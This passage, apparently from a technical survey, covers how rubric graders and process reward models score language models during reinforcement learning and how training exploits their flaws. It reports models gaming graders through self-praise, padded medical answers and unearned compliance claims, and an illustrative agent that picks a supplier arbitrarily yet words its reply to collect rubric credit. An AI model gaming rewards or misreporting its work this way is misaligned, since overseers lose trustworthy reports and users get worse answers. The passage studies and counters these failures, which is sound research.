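With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. An agreement figure of 83% can therefore mislead, because it was measured on responses from before training, and training then favours the responses the grader gets wrong.

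The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Graders can also have biases unrelated to the rubric. He, Li and colleagues had to add criteria against self-praise in responses, and Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied self-praise and other features under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3-4B on the ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader detected a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise.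 Because they logged the ordinary score separately, they could see when the model started to raise its bonus at the expense of that score.

This happened in six of eight settings. Blessings took over after about 68 steps in medical training, but self-praise took about 460 steps there and 478 in instruction-following, probably because it had been more common in poor answers early in training. A short pilot run could easily miss a problem that develops this slowly. Self-praise still did the most damage to the skill being trained. The self-praising model scored 23.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus and 31.7 for the untrained model. The experiment doesn't show how common the bias is in real graders, because the researchers added it themselves.

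### Criteria that nobody wrote

A strong grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves out what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models compare the medical model trained with the strong grader against the untrained model. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

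The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether the content was correct or on leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not rebalance a rubric and train on it again.

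One of the training rubrics that Yang and colleagues print is for a question about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and a third calls for a brief answer that keeps to the age range. A model can collect most of the points by explaining the anatomy, even though the user wanted only the age range.

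### Sums that buy back the essential point

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the scoring formula. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, using the usual weighted sum of criteria, and measured two things. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, kept out of training, for whether the response makes the right decision for the user. One of these criteria is whether the response clearly states an emergency referral.

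Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. A language model scored the responses, but its scores agreed with individual physicians (0.62) almost as much as the physicians agreed with one another (0.65).

With a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether to go to hospital, and is much easier to produce. To address this, ProRubric sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the decision. In an emergency, these stages might be ruling out dangers, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays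 urgent care", which cancels the group's credit.

The folder rubric shows how this changes the incentives. Put criteria 1, 3 and 4, which cover what must survive, in one group and criteria 2 and 5 in another. An agent that destroys the only copy of old_fixtures but meets the other four criteria now scores 0.4 instead of 0.8. The value of improving on a criterion also changes:

- weighted sum: the criterion's share of the weight
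- grouped: the group's share of the weight × the probability that the response meets the rest of the group

Suppose the agent keeps old_fixtures (criterion 1) only 20% of the time but meets criterion 3 and criterion 4 each 90% of the time, and the three outcomes are independent. Under the sum, raising any of these probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the expected score. With grouping, the same improvement adds 0.049 for criterion 1 but only 0.011 for criterion 3 or 4.

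The researchers compared ProRubric with several simpler changes.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
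| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria made little difference. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, but a far simpler change, having the grader read the original checklist and give one overall mark, recovered almost the same amount. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

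Even with ProRubric, the medical model ended well below where it started. Credit still adds up across groups, so extra material still raises the score, and the model's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The paper presents the scoring formula as the main cause of the decline, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria. The results are consistent with a combination of the two, since most of the decline remained after the formula changed, and a failure clause partly serves to add a missing criterion.

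### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. Within a step, the same criteria apply to all responses to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The method is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, from earning reward every time.

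Late in training, Qwen3-8B's average score from the stronger grader was 30.1 in medicine with half the criteria left out, compared with 28.2 with all of them included. In science, it was 57.4, compared with 50.4. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

The medical evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The largest medical gain, 3.0 points, comes from a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without. A second dropout run with the same model averaged 23.1, no better than without dropout. The researchers did not repeat any other setting. The science results are more convincing, because dropout helped at all three model sizes and both main dropout rates.

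Dropout also had little effect on the best score a model reached at any point in training. A developer who can periodically run a stronger grader could get much of the benefit by stopping training when that grader's scores peak.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, meeting the requirement still earns some reward. Removing the three as a block raises the 12.5% to 50%. The paper reports further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weak second run. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout did better.

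This method needs some care with rubrics for interpretive choices, because it can remove a criterion that must always count. It always keeps at least three criteria, so it could remove two of the five in the folder rubric, and criterion 1 would then be missing from 40% of training steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria, though they haven't tested this.

### Attacking the rubric before training

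*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, for finding gaps in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly. For example, a rubric that checks only whether the response names Paris as the capital of France would pass an answer that puts Paris in Asia. If a separate judge confirms that the defect is serious, another model revises the rubric until the bad response loses credit, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. This continues for up to seven rounds.

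The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. RubricArmor's accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response.

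The paper also reports training three small models on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were tiny, such as 42.4% against 42.2% on one version of AlpacaEval. The paper calls its evidence on gaming "indirect" and doesn't report whether rubric scores and quality diverged during training.

A developer could test an interpretive rubric this way by telling the attacking model to meet every criterion while acting on a reading that no careful reader would support. The judge that confirms defects must accept defensible readings, or repairs to the rubric will gradually cause it to mark judgement calls as errors.

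### How a model can avoid settling the meaning

None of these studies tested interpretive choices, but the same incentives apply. A rubric for the earlier request to pay "the usual supplier" might have five equally weighted criteria. The response should point out the ambiguity, name both suppliers, state which one it assumed, and warn that payments are hard to reverse. It should also either pay the supplier the payment history supports or ask before paying.

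An agent could name both suppliers, add the warning, say which one it assumed the person meant, and pay that one, having picked it only because it comes first alphabetically. That earns 0.8, although nothing in the response helps show which supplier the person meant. If the agent adds that it "carefully followed the instruction", a lenient grader may infer that it checked the payment history and award the last point too.

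The rubric should group its criteria so that the agent earns credit for stating an assumption only if it also has evidence for the choice or asks before paying. A failure clause could cancel the credit if the agent pays without evidence, however many alternatives it lists. The rubric shouldn't penalise the agent merely for listing readings, because an answer to an ambiguous question sometimes ought to cover several.

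A developer can test for these incentives before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how many points each edit added to or subtracted from the reward.

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |

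A harmless paraphrase changed the rewards by about one point, so deleting the most important advice made no detectable difference under the weighted sum. To test an interpretive rubric, the developer could delete the part of a good response that settles which interpretation to use and check that the score drops sharply. Adding far-fetched interpretations, a stock caveat or a claim of compliance should not raise the score.

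### Checks to run during training

Held-out criteria are the most direct check, but they have to differ in kind from the training criteria. In the medical experiment, coverage rose even on new conversations, because its criteria rewarded much the same things as training did. For interpretive choices, the held-out criteria should test whether the response settled on a defensible reading and acted on it. The first check should come early, because appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps when the researchers retrained the medical model with a weighted sum.

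A second grading model, preferably a stronger one from another model family, should score a sample of responses both with and without the rubric. The warning sign is that its scores fall while the training scores rise. A constant gap may only mean that one grader is stricter. The second model can also be wrong, so human judges are needed when graders disagree sharply. When comparing science answers without a rubric, for example, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs where it chose a winner, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%.

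Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require another grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. While training was working, this difference shrank. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

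Response length is the easiest thing to monitor. The medical model trained on a weighted sum wrote four times as much as the untrained one. A sudden increase in length is a reason to read the responses, but a length limit won't fix the cause, as the 42% shorter answers in that experiment showed.

People should regularly read the highest-scoring responses and compare those from early and late in training. Wang and colleagues built an automated log reader that compares responses from different stages of training. It located the start of gaming to within 20 steps on average across six runs, while monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. For interpretive choices, reviewers should write down which reading each response adopted and what supports it before they see its score. If they often can't tell which reading a response adopted, the rubric is rewarding discussion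 of the ambiguity instead of a decision about it.

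## Scoring reasoning step by step, and why maths graders transfer poorly

Scoring a model's reasoning reveals more directly how it settled an ambiguity than scoring its response does. The most developed tool for this is the process reward model, a grader that scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Researchers built these graders for mathematics, where they work well. Graders trained on maths have helped very little in law or philosophy, and interpretive choices are probably even harder to grade.

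### Labels, training and combined scores

To train a process reward model, developers divide written solutions into steps, usually at blank lines, and give each step a label: 1 if it is sound given everything before it, and 0 if it isn't. Write z_t for the label of step t and r_t for the grader's score, which runs from 0 to 1. Training minimises

loss = −(1/T) × Σ [z_t log r_t + (1 − z_t) log(1 − r_t)]

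The sum runs from the first step to step T, which is the first unsound step or, in a sound solution, the last step. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. Giving an unsound step 0.9 adds 2.3, while giving it 0.6 adds 0.9. Developers usually discard the steps after the first unsound one because they assume those steps inherit the error.

The trained grader produces one score per step, which the developer then has to combine. The two common rules are

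minimum = the lowest of r₁, r₂, …, r_T

product = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here T is the number of steps. If each r_t is the probability that a step is sound given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole chain is sound. The product shrinks as solutions get longer. For example, twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36 but a minimum of 0.95. Some developers use the average or the last step's score instead. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got the best results with the minimum, while *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice made little difference.

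Developers can use the combined score to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model in reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence on transfer concerns picking solutions.

### Origins in school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first careful comparison of training on final answers and training on reasoning steps, using GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Training on final answers alone gave about as many correct answers as training on steps, and needed fewer labels. But sound reasoning required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. The paper's methods cut the rate of wrong answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The second figure matters more for interpretive choices, because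 reaching a correct answer through faulty reasoning is like an agent guessing from a folder's name and happening to be right.

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage in accuracy too. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems, a dataset now known as PRM800K. A model wrote 1,860 solutions per problem, and a grader picked one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether the final answer was right. The most common answer was correct for 69.6%.

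An outcome reward model is trained on labels based only on the final answer, but it takes the whole solution as input, so it differs from a behaviour score.

### Labelling steps by sampling continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for an automatic substitute. One method stops a solution after step t, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often it reaches the known answer:

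label of step t = continuations that reach the known answer / all continuations

If seven of eight continuations from a step succeed, the step gets 0.875. A more lenient version gives the step a 1 if any continuation succeeds. The Math-Shepherd dataset has labels of this kind for 445,000 maths solutions, produced without human annotation.

These labels measure whether a model can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is sound. A capable model often recovers from a mistake, so the mistaken step gets a good label. Continuation labels can therefore produce a poor grader even in mathematics. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader on the Math-Shepherd labels and tested it on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first wrong step. On the benchmark's primary-school problems, the grader located the error in 42.5%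 of flawed solutions and correctly passed 97.4% of sound ones. On the hardest set of olympiad problems, it still passed 91.3% of sound solutions but located only 4.2% of errors.

### What happens in other subjects

Zeng and colleagues tested maths-trained graders on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They took up to 150 questions per subject, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each. The baseline was a majority vote among the 16 answers. With a grader, each solution's vote was weighted by its lowest step score. The researchers also trained their own grader, VersaPRM, on questions from all 14 subjects. The table compares VersaPRM with a Qwen grader trained on PRM800K.

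| Subject | Majority vote | Maths-trained grader | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.7 | +3.7 |

The maths-trained grader helped in physics, where much of the reasoning is calculation, but hardly at all in law, philosophy or history. With 145 law questions, its gain amounts to about half a question, while VersaPRM's is 11 or 12 questions. (The paper's abstract credits the Qwen grader with 1.3 points in law, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to a grader trained on Math-Shepherd.)

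Lee and colleagues tested whether scoring each step is useful outside mathematics. They compared process reward models, which judge each step, with outcome reward models, which judge the whole solution. Each type had two versions, one that outputs a score directly and one that first writes an assessment. In mathematics, the direct process model beat the direct outcome model, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the two did about equally well. Of all four models, the outcome model that writes an assessment did best, and the process model that writes one did worst.

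This comparison partly reflects the quality of the labels. The outcome models were trained on the benchmark's answer key, while the process models were trained on step labels that a language model wrote for VersaPRM. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of those labels by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. Lee and colleagues found that corrupting the step labels in PRM800K made the direct process model perform much worse. Better step labels might therefore have narrowed the gap.

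Jia and colleagues used the same machine-labelled data, MMLU-Pro-CoT, to measure how well a grader can find the first error outside mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the step labels of 67,337 solutions and tested it on 8,360 others. It located the first error in 77.1% of flawed solutions but passed only 36.4% of sound ones, giving an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 49.5. A second model, which learned only whether each solution contained an error, reached an F1 of 46.0. This second method scored 64.3 when trained and tested on maths with human labels.

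Some of the labels used to test the grader on MMLU-Pro-CoT are wrong, so its low score there may count some correct judgements as errors. Even so, a grader that rejects nearly two thirds of sound solutions would penalise many careful agents along with the careless ones if it were used to judge interpretive choices.

Each question in all these tests also has one listed answer, which interpretive choices often lack. The labellers could use that answer to judge the steps, and the researchers could use it to judge the grader. Fan and colleagues reported that outcome-only training can teach a model to check steps in maths, but this training also needs known outcomes. For an ambiguous instruction, the developer may know what one person meant, but a grader can't work out from that which other readings were defensible.

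### Labels that follow the answer key

In the earlier test folder example, reading A is that the developer wants the agent to delete whatever a script can rebuild, including old_fixtures. Reading B is that the developer wants the folder tidier without losing anything. Suppose the agent has read the project notes and written, "The script can rebuild old_fixtures, but the developer may still want to keep it." A labelling model continues from this step eight times, deleting the subfolder in five continuations and keeping it in three.

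The step's label is 5/8 (0.625) if the answer key is A and 3/8 (0.375) if it is B, although the agent had the same evidence and wrote the same sentence in both cases. A developer who counts anything above 0.5 as sound would train the grader to approve the sentence under key A and reject it under key B. With eight continuations, the label is also a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.17.

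The version that accepts any successful continuation avoids this reversal, since the step gets a 1 under either key, but it moves the problem to the next step. Once the agent writes "so I will delete it", all eight continuations will probably delete the subfolder, and the label will be 1 under A and 0 under B. Under B, the whole penalty then falls on the step where the agent commits to a defensible reading, because that reading doesn't match the key.

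Continuation labels can even favour the guessing agent. Suppose it writes: "The folder is called old, so it is disposable." All eight continuations delete the subfolder, which earns a label of 1 under A and 0 under B. If 60% of developers who give this instruction mean A, the average labels are

careful step: 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.525

guessing step: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

More data wouldn't correct this, because the label rewards a step for making the majority reading more likely. The careful step loses credit for leaving the question open, even though the evidence doesn't settle it at that point.

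Using a language model to label the steps directly doesn't remove the reliance on an answer key either. Zeng and colleagues gave their labelling model the correct answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps, and told it that contradicting the correct answer made a step bad. Without the answer and definitions, the model's agreement with the researchers' own judgement on solutions originally labelled sound fell from 83% to 7%. The test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, but the researchers considered both important. A labeller given the key for reading B would have grounds to mark the careful agent's decision as an error, but without any key it may be too unreliable to use.

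Lee and colleagues recommend outcome reward models when step labels are noisy. That advice makes sense for multiple-choice questions, where the answer key is usually right. When an instruction is ambiguous, outcome labels are noisy too, because a defensible interpretation counts as a failure whenever the person meant something else.

### Considerations that are not links in a chain

Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores treats reasoning as a chain. In a proof, one invalid step means the conclusion doesn't follow, however good the other steps are. Jia and colleagues state this assumption as the principle that a reasoning chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

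Interpretation often works differently. The agent has several pieces of evidence about what the developer meant, none of which settles the question, and it has to weigh them together. Suppose A and B start out equally likely. The note about the script makes A four times as likely relative to B, and the word "old" in the folder's name, taken separately, makes it one and a half times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are

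4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 in favour of A

The name is weak evidence, but it raises the probability of A from 80%, based on the notes alone, to 86%.

A step grader might reasonably give the step about the notes 0.9 and the step about the name 0.4. When the agent adds the name to its reasoning, the minimum drops from 0.9 to 0.4 and the product from 0.9 to 0.36, even though the conclusion now has more support. An agent trained on either score would learn to mention only its best argument. Either score would also reward it for leaving out weak evidence against its preferred reading. A grader needs to see that evidence to tell a considered choice from a one-sided one.

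Sometimes the rest of an argument does depend on one interpretive step. If the agent relies on the script and the notes describe a script for a different folder, the rest of its case for deletion fails. A low minimum step score is appropriate there. But a process reward model trained on proofs can't distinguish a premise on which everything depends from a consideration that adds a little weight.

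*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) shows that treating reasoning as a chain of steps can work well in a subject that suits it, formal logic. Chi and Wang generate logical arguments with a symbolic prover, insert an error at a chosen step, and recompute the later steps as if the error were true. For most types of error, the prover confirms that the altered conclusion can't be derived from the steps before it. This gives exact labels without human annotators. When a grader trained on these arguments chose among eight Llama solutions, average accuracy on seven logic benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 59.1%.

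The careful agent in the folder example would fail the same test. A careful reader could use the instruction and a note about a script to support the conclusion "the developer wants old_fixtures deleted", but it doesn't follow logically from them. The test would therefore count the first interpretive step in almost any trace (the model's written reasoning from start to finish) as the trace's first error. Chi and Wang say their method most naturally suits subjects with a fairly explicit logical form. Transfer was weak even between logic and mathematics. Training on 20,000 of the synthetic examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2, still far below what graders trained on maths achieve.

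### Readings that the model considers and rejects

A careful interpreter often raises a reading in order to rule it out. One version of the agent might reason in three steps:

1. The notes say that a script rebuilds old_fixtures. (0.9)
2. "Clean up" might mean only putting the files in order. (0.3)
3. The developer mentions the release, which makes removing files more likely, so I will delete the subfolder. (0.9)

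Another version includes the first and last steps but doesn't consider the reading in between. The scores are illustrative, and the step that leads away from the final choice gets a low one.

| Way of combining scores | Considered and rejected the reading (0.9, 0.3, 0.9) | Never considered it (0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 |

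The agent that considered more readings scores lower under three of the rules and ties under the fourth. In reinforcement learning, these scores would train the model to stop considering alternatives, or at least to stop writing them down.

Whether a rejected reading gets a low score depends on the grader's training. The instructions for labelling VersaPRM's data allow a step in the wrong direction if it is a logical approach, but they also count a step as bad if it leads to a dead end. A labeller could apply either rule to the second step above.

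There is better evidence that process reward models handle changes of direction badly. Lee and colleagues found that in 15.3% of the ProcessBench cases they examined, the solution contained an error but still reached the correct answer. Process reward models were particularly poor at recognising that these solutions had ended correctly, and did worse when the underlying model was larger. Outcome reward models did better and improved with size. Their performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so they were doing more than recognising correct answers. The folder case is less demanding, because these solutions contained real mistakes and raising a possible reading is not a mistake.

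Longer reasoning also gives the grader more chances to be wrong. If it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it will flag at least one step in 23% of sound five-step traces and 40% of sound ten-step traces. Lee and colleagues show more generally that, under certain assumptions about how grading errors vary and correlate, a process reward model's expected squared error, measured on a log scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Their data only partly fit this. Across subjects, longer solutions went with smaller gains for the process model that writes an assessment (correlation −0.61), but solution length was almost unrelated to gains for the direct process model (−0.06).

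One remedy is to separate the model's exploration from its path to the answer. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction using the example of philosophy, where open-ended problems require looking at an idea from several angles. A language model first compresses each trace into the steps that influenced the final answer. A judge then checks the compressed trace against a list of errors taken from earlier failures, about 250 per subject, and marks it as incorrect if any applies.

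Compression seemed to help a lot. Without it, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect traces) fell from 0.68 to 0.49 in coding, from 0.59 to 0.53 in maths and from 0.71 to 0.60 in chemical engineering. Part of the drop occurred because some uncompressed traces were too long for the judge and the researchers had to cut them off. On philosophy and psychology questions, the list of errors didn't help; balanced accuracy was 0.567 with it and 0.571 without it. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of two different fields and the lack of expert labels for the traces, which is plausible but untested.

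For interpretive choices, compression can discard the evidence most needed for grading. If compression removes the second step above, the careful trace becomes identical to the hasty one. Both then get the same score, which is better than the careful agent losing, but it gets no credit for considering the alternative. The summariser could instead keep a rejected reading whenever ruling it out helped settle the choice, but it would then have to make its own interpretive judgement before grading began.

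Jia and colleagues suggest something similar for reasoning that backtracks. They would represent the trace as a graph of premises and conclusions, delete whatever the model has retracted, and score what remains after each step. A step that corrects a mistake would then raise the score. They haven't tested the idea. It would also treat a rejected reading as a retracted claim and delete it, losing the same evidence.

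### How much broader training and reasoning graders help

Step graders can help outside mathematics when their training covers other subjects. In the subjects furthest from maths, VersaPRM's average gain over majority voting was 3.3 points, compared with 0.4 for the Qwen grader. Some of this gain could come from practice with MMLU-Pro's format, because VersaPRM's training questions came from the same benchmark. To check, Zeng and colleagues trained one grader on only the maths questions and another on an equally large random selection from all subjects. The second did better both inside and outside mathematics, so the variety of subjects mattered too.

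Having the grader reason before it gives a score can also help. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,000 written checks of maths solutions, selected because their verdicts matched human step labels. This took about 8,000 labels, or 1% of the PRM800K dataset. The resulting grader beat graders that were trained on the full dataset and scored without reasoning first, by 8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 4.5% on programming problems, neither of which it had seen in training. Written checks also let a developer see why a grader objected to a step, which helps reveal whether it has mistaken an unusual reading for an error.

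Lee and colleagues found less favourable results for this kind of grader in subjects such as science and programming, which are closer to mathematics than interpretation is. Across 14 subjects, writing out an assessment helped a grader that judged the whole solution but not one that judged it step by step. They attribute part of the difference to the training data. A written assessment stayed in the training set only if its verdicts matched the existing labels, and for the step-by-step grader every verdict up to the first error had to match. Assessments of long solutions rarely met this requirement, so the grader learned mostly from short ones. Looser filtering and corrected labels didn't improve its performance.

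The whole-solution grader that writes an assessment performed better but was slower, taking 0.057 seconds per MMLU-Pro solution compared with 0.0005 for either direct grader. This roughly hundredfold increase is manageable when a developer is checking a few thousand interpretive choices, but it adds a lot of computing time when a training run produces millions of responses.

Neither improvement removes the need for suitable labels. To get VersaPRM's gains on interpretive choices, a developer would need reasoning traces about ambiguous instructions. The people labelling them would have to judge each step against the text and context, without having seen the intended reading. These gains also don't show that the graders would be safe to train against. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether VersaPRM would work as a reward in reinforcement learning, and Jia and colleagues warn that models can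 learn to game process reward models too.

A process reward model is most useful on the parts of an interpretive trace that resemble a maths problem. A grader can check the claim "The notes describe a script that rebuilds old_fixtures" against the command log, and the case for deletion fails without it. For steps of this kind, it is reasonable to use the lowest step score as the overall score. A grader needs criteria that apply to the whole trace to judge whether the agent gave proper weight to the notes, the name and the mention of a release.

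## Writing criteria for interpretive reasoning

A grader can judge a whole piece of interpretive reasoning even when no step has a right answer. The criteria have to describe what a careful reader would do to reach any defensible reading. Six criteria cover most cases. For each one, the grader gives a reasoning trace 0 points if it omits the relevant consideration, 1 if it only mentions it, and 2 if it uses it to make the choice.

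| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the ambiguous term | Says that the instruction is unclear | Identifies the word or gap that changes what to do |
| Names the live readings | Lists readings | Says what each would lead the agent to do, and leaves out far-fetched ones |
| Uses evidence from text and context | Cites a true fact | Explains which reading the fact supports |
| Weighs the cost of error | Says that a mistake is possible | Compares the possible mistakes and checks whether they can be undone |
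| Reaches a conclusion that follows | States a conclusion | Chooses what the evidence and costs support, which may be to ask |
| Acts on the conclusion | Carries out part of it | Does what it concluded and nothing more |

The first two criteria are there because an agent that never notices that "clean up" has two meanings can choose between them only by accident. The third and fifth apply He and colleagues' conditions for a reasonable reading (relevance, groundedness and consistency) to the model's own reasoning. The consequences of a mistake need their own criterion because evidence alone doesn't settle whether to act. Odds of 6 to 1 that the developer wants old_fixtures gone may justify deleting it if a script can rebuild it, but probably not if it is the only copy. The last criterion prevents good reasoning from earning full marks when the agent doesn't act on it.

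None of the six criteria favours a particular reading, so an agent that deletes the subfolder and an agent that keeps it can both score 12. An agent also earns credit for considering a reading and rejecting it, a step that a step-by-step grader would often mark down.

If the first two criteria applied to every prompt, the model would learn to invent ambiguities in clear instructions. When an instruction is clear, the grader should skip those two criteria and deduct points for far-fetched readings. The training set should include plenty of prompts with clear instructions.

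### Scoring the two agents

Suppose the careful agent writes: "'Clean up' could mean deleting what the project doesn't need or just organizing the files. According to the notes, a script rebuilds old_fixtures, and people often remove such files before a release. The script will restore the subfolder if the developer wants it back, so I'll delete it." The guessing agent writes: "The folder is called old, so it is disposable. I'll delete it."

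| Criterion | Careful agent | Guessing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous term | 2 | 0 |
| Live readings | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of error | 1 | 0 |
| Conclusion | 2 | 1 |
| Action | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11/12 (0.92) | 4/12 (0.33) |

The careful agent loses a point because it could have run the script first and didn't. The guessing agent gets a point for evidence because the name is a real fact about the folder. It gets another for stating a conclusion, although the name alone hardly supports it. Neither score depends on whether the script still works.

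### Criteria for questions with no answer key

*MoReBench* (2025) is the most relevant test of such criteria, because most of its questions are open. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue for the sake of medical research or turn back because a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, each weighted from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma.

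The researchers then graded the private reasoning of 14 models from 2025. (For closed models they generally had only summaries of it.)

| Kind of criterion | Share of all criteria | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Reasons clearly, with support | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Explains how the considerations interact | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Clarifies the available actions | 16.1% | 50.1% |
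| Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

Apart from harmlessness, the kinds are about equally hard, though weighing is slightly harder than listing. Scores barely correlated with results on four other benchmarks, two of which test maths and coding. Fourteen models are too few to say much about this, but the result is consistent with the poor transfer of maths graders.

People can apply criteria like these consistently. Two experts who judged the same model responses reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.75. As a grader, GPT-OSS-120B reached an F1 of at least 76.3 for every model and type of dilemma, close to GPT-5's 77.5. It cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5.

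The instructions to the experts require each criterion to describe something that most good responses would include, whichever line of argument they take. Any rubric for judgement calls should adopt this rule. The criterion "Recognises that the test data is worth keeping" breaks it by assuming one reading. "States what the notes imply about recovering old_fixtures" follows it, because a good argument for either reading would do this.

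To check that the rubrics didn't favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for 30 dilemmas. One group argued for a randomly assigned conclusion and another for the opposite. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

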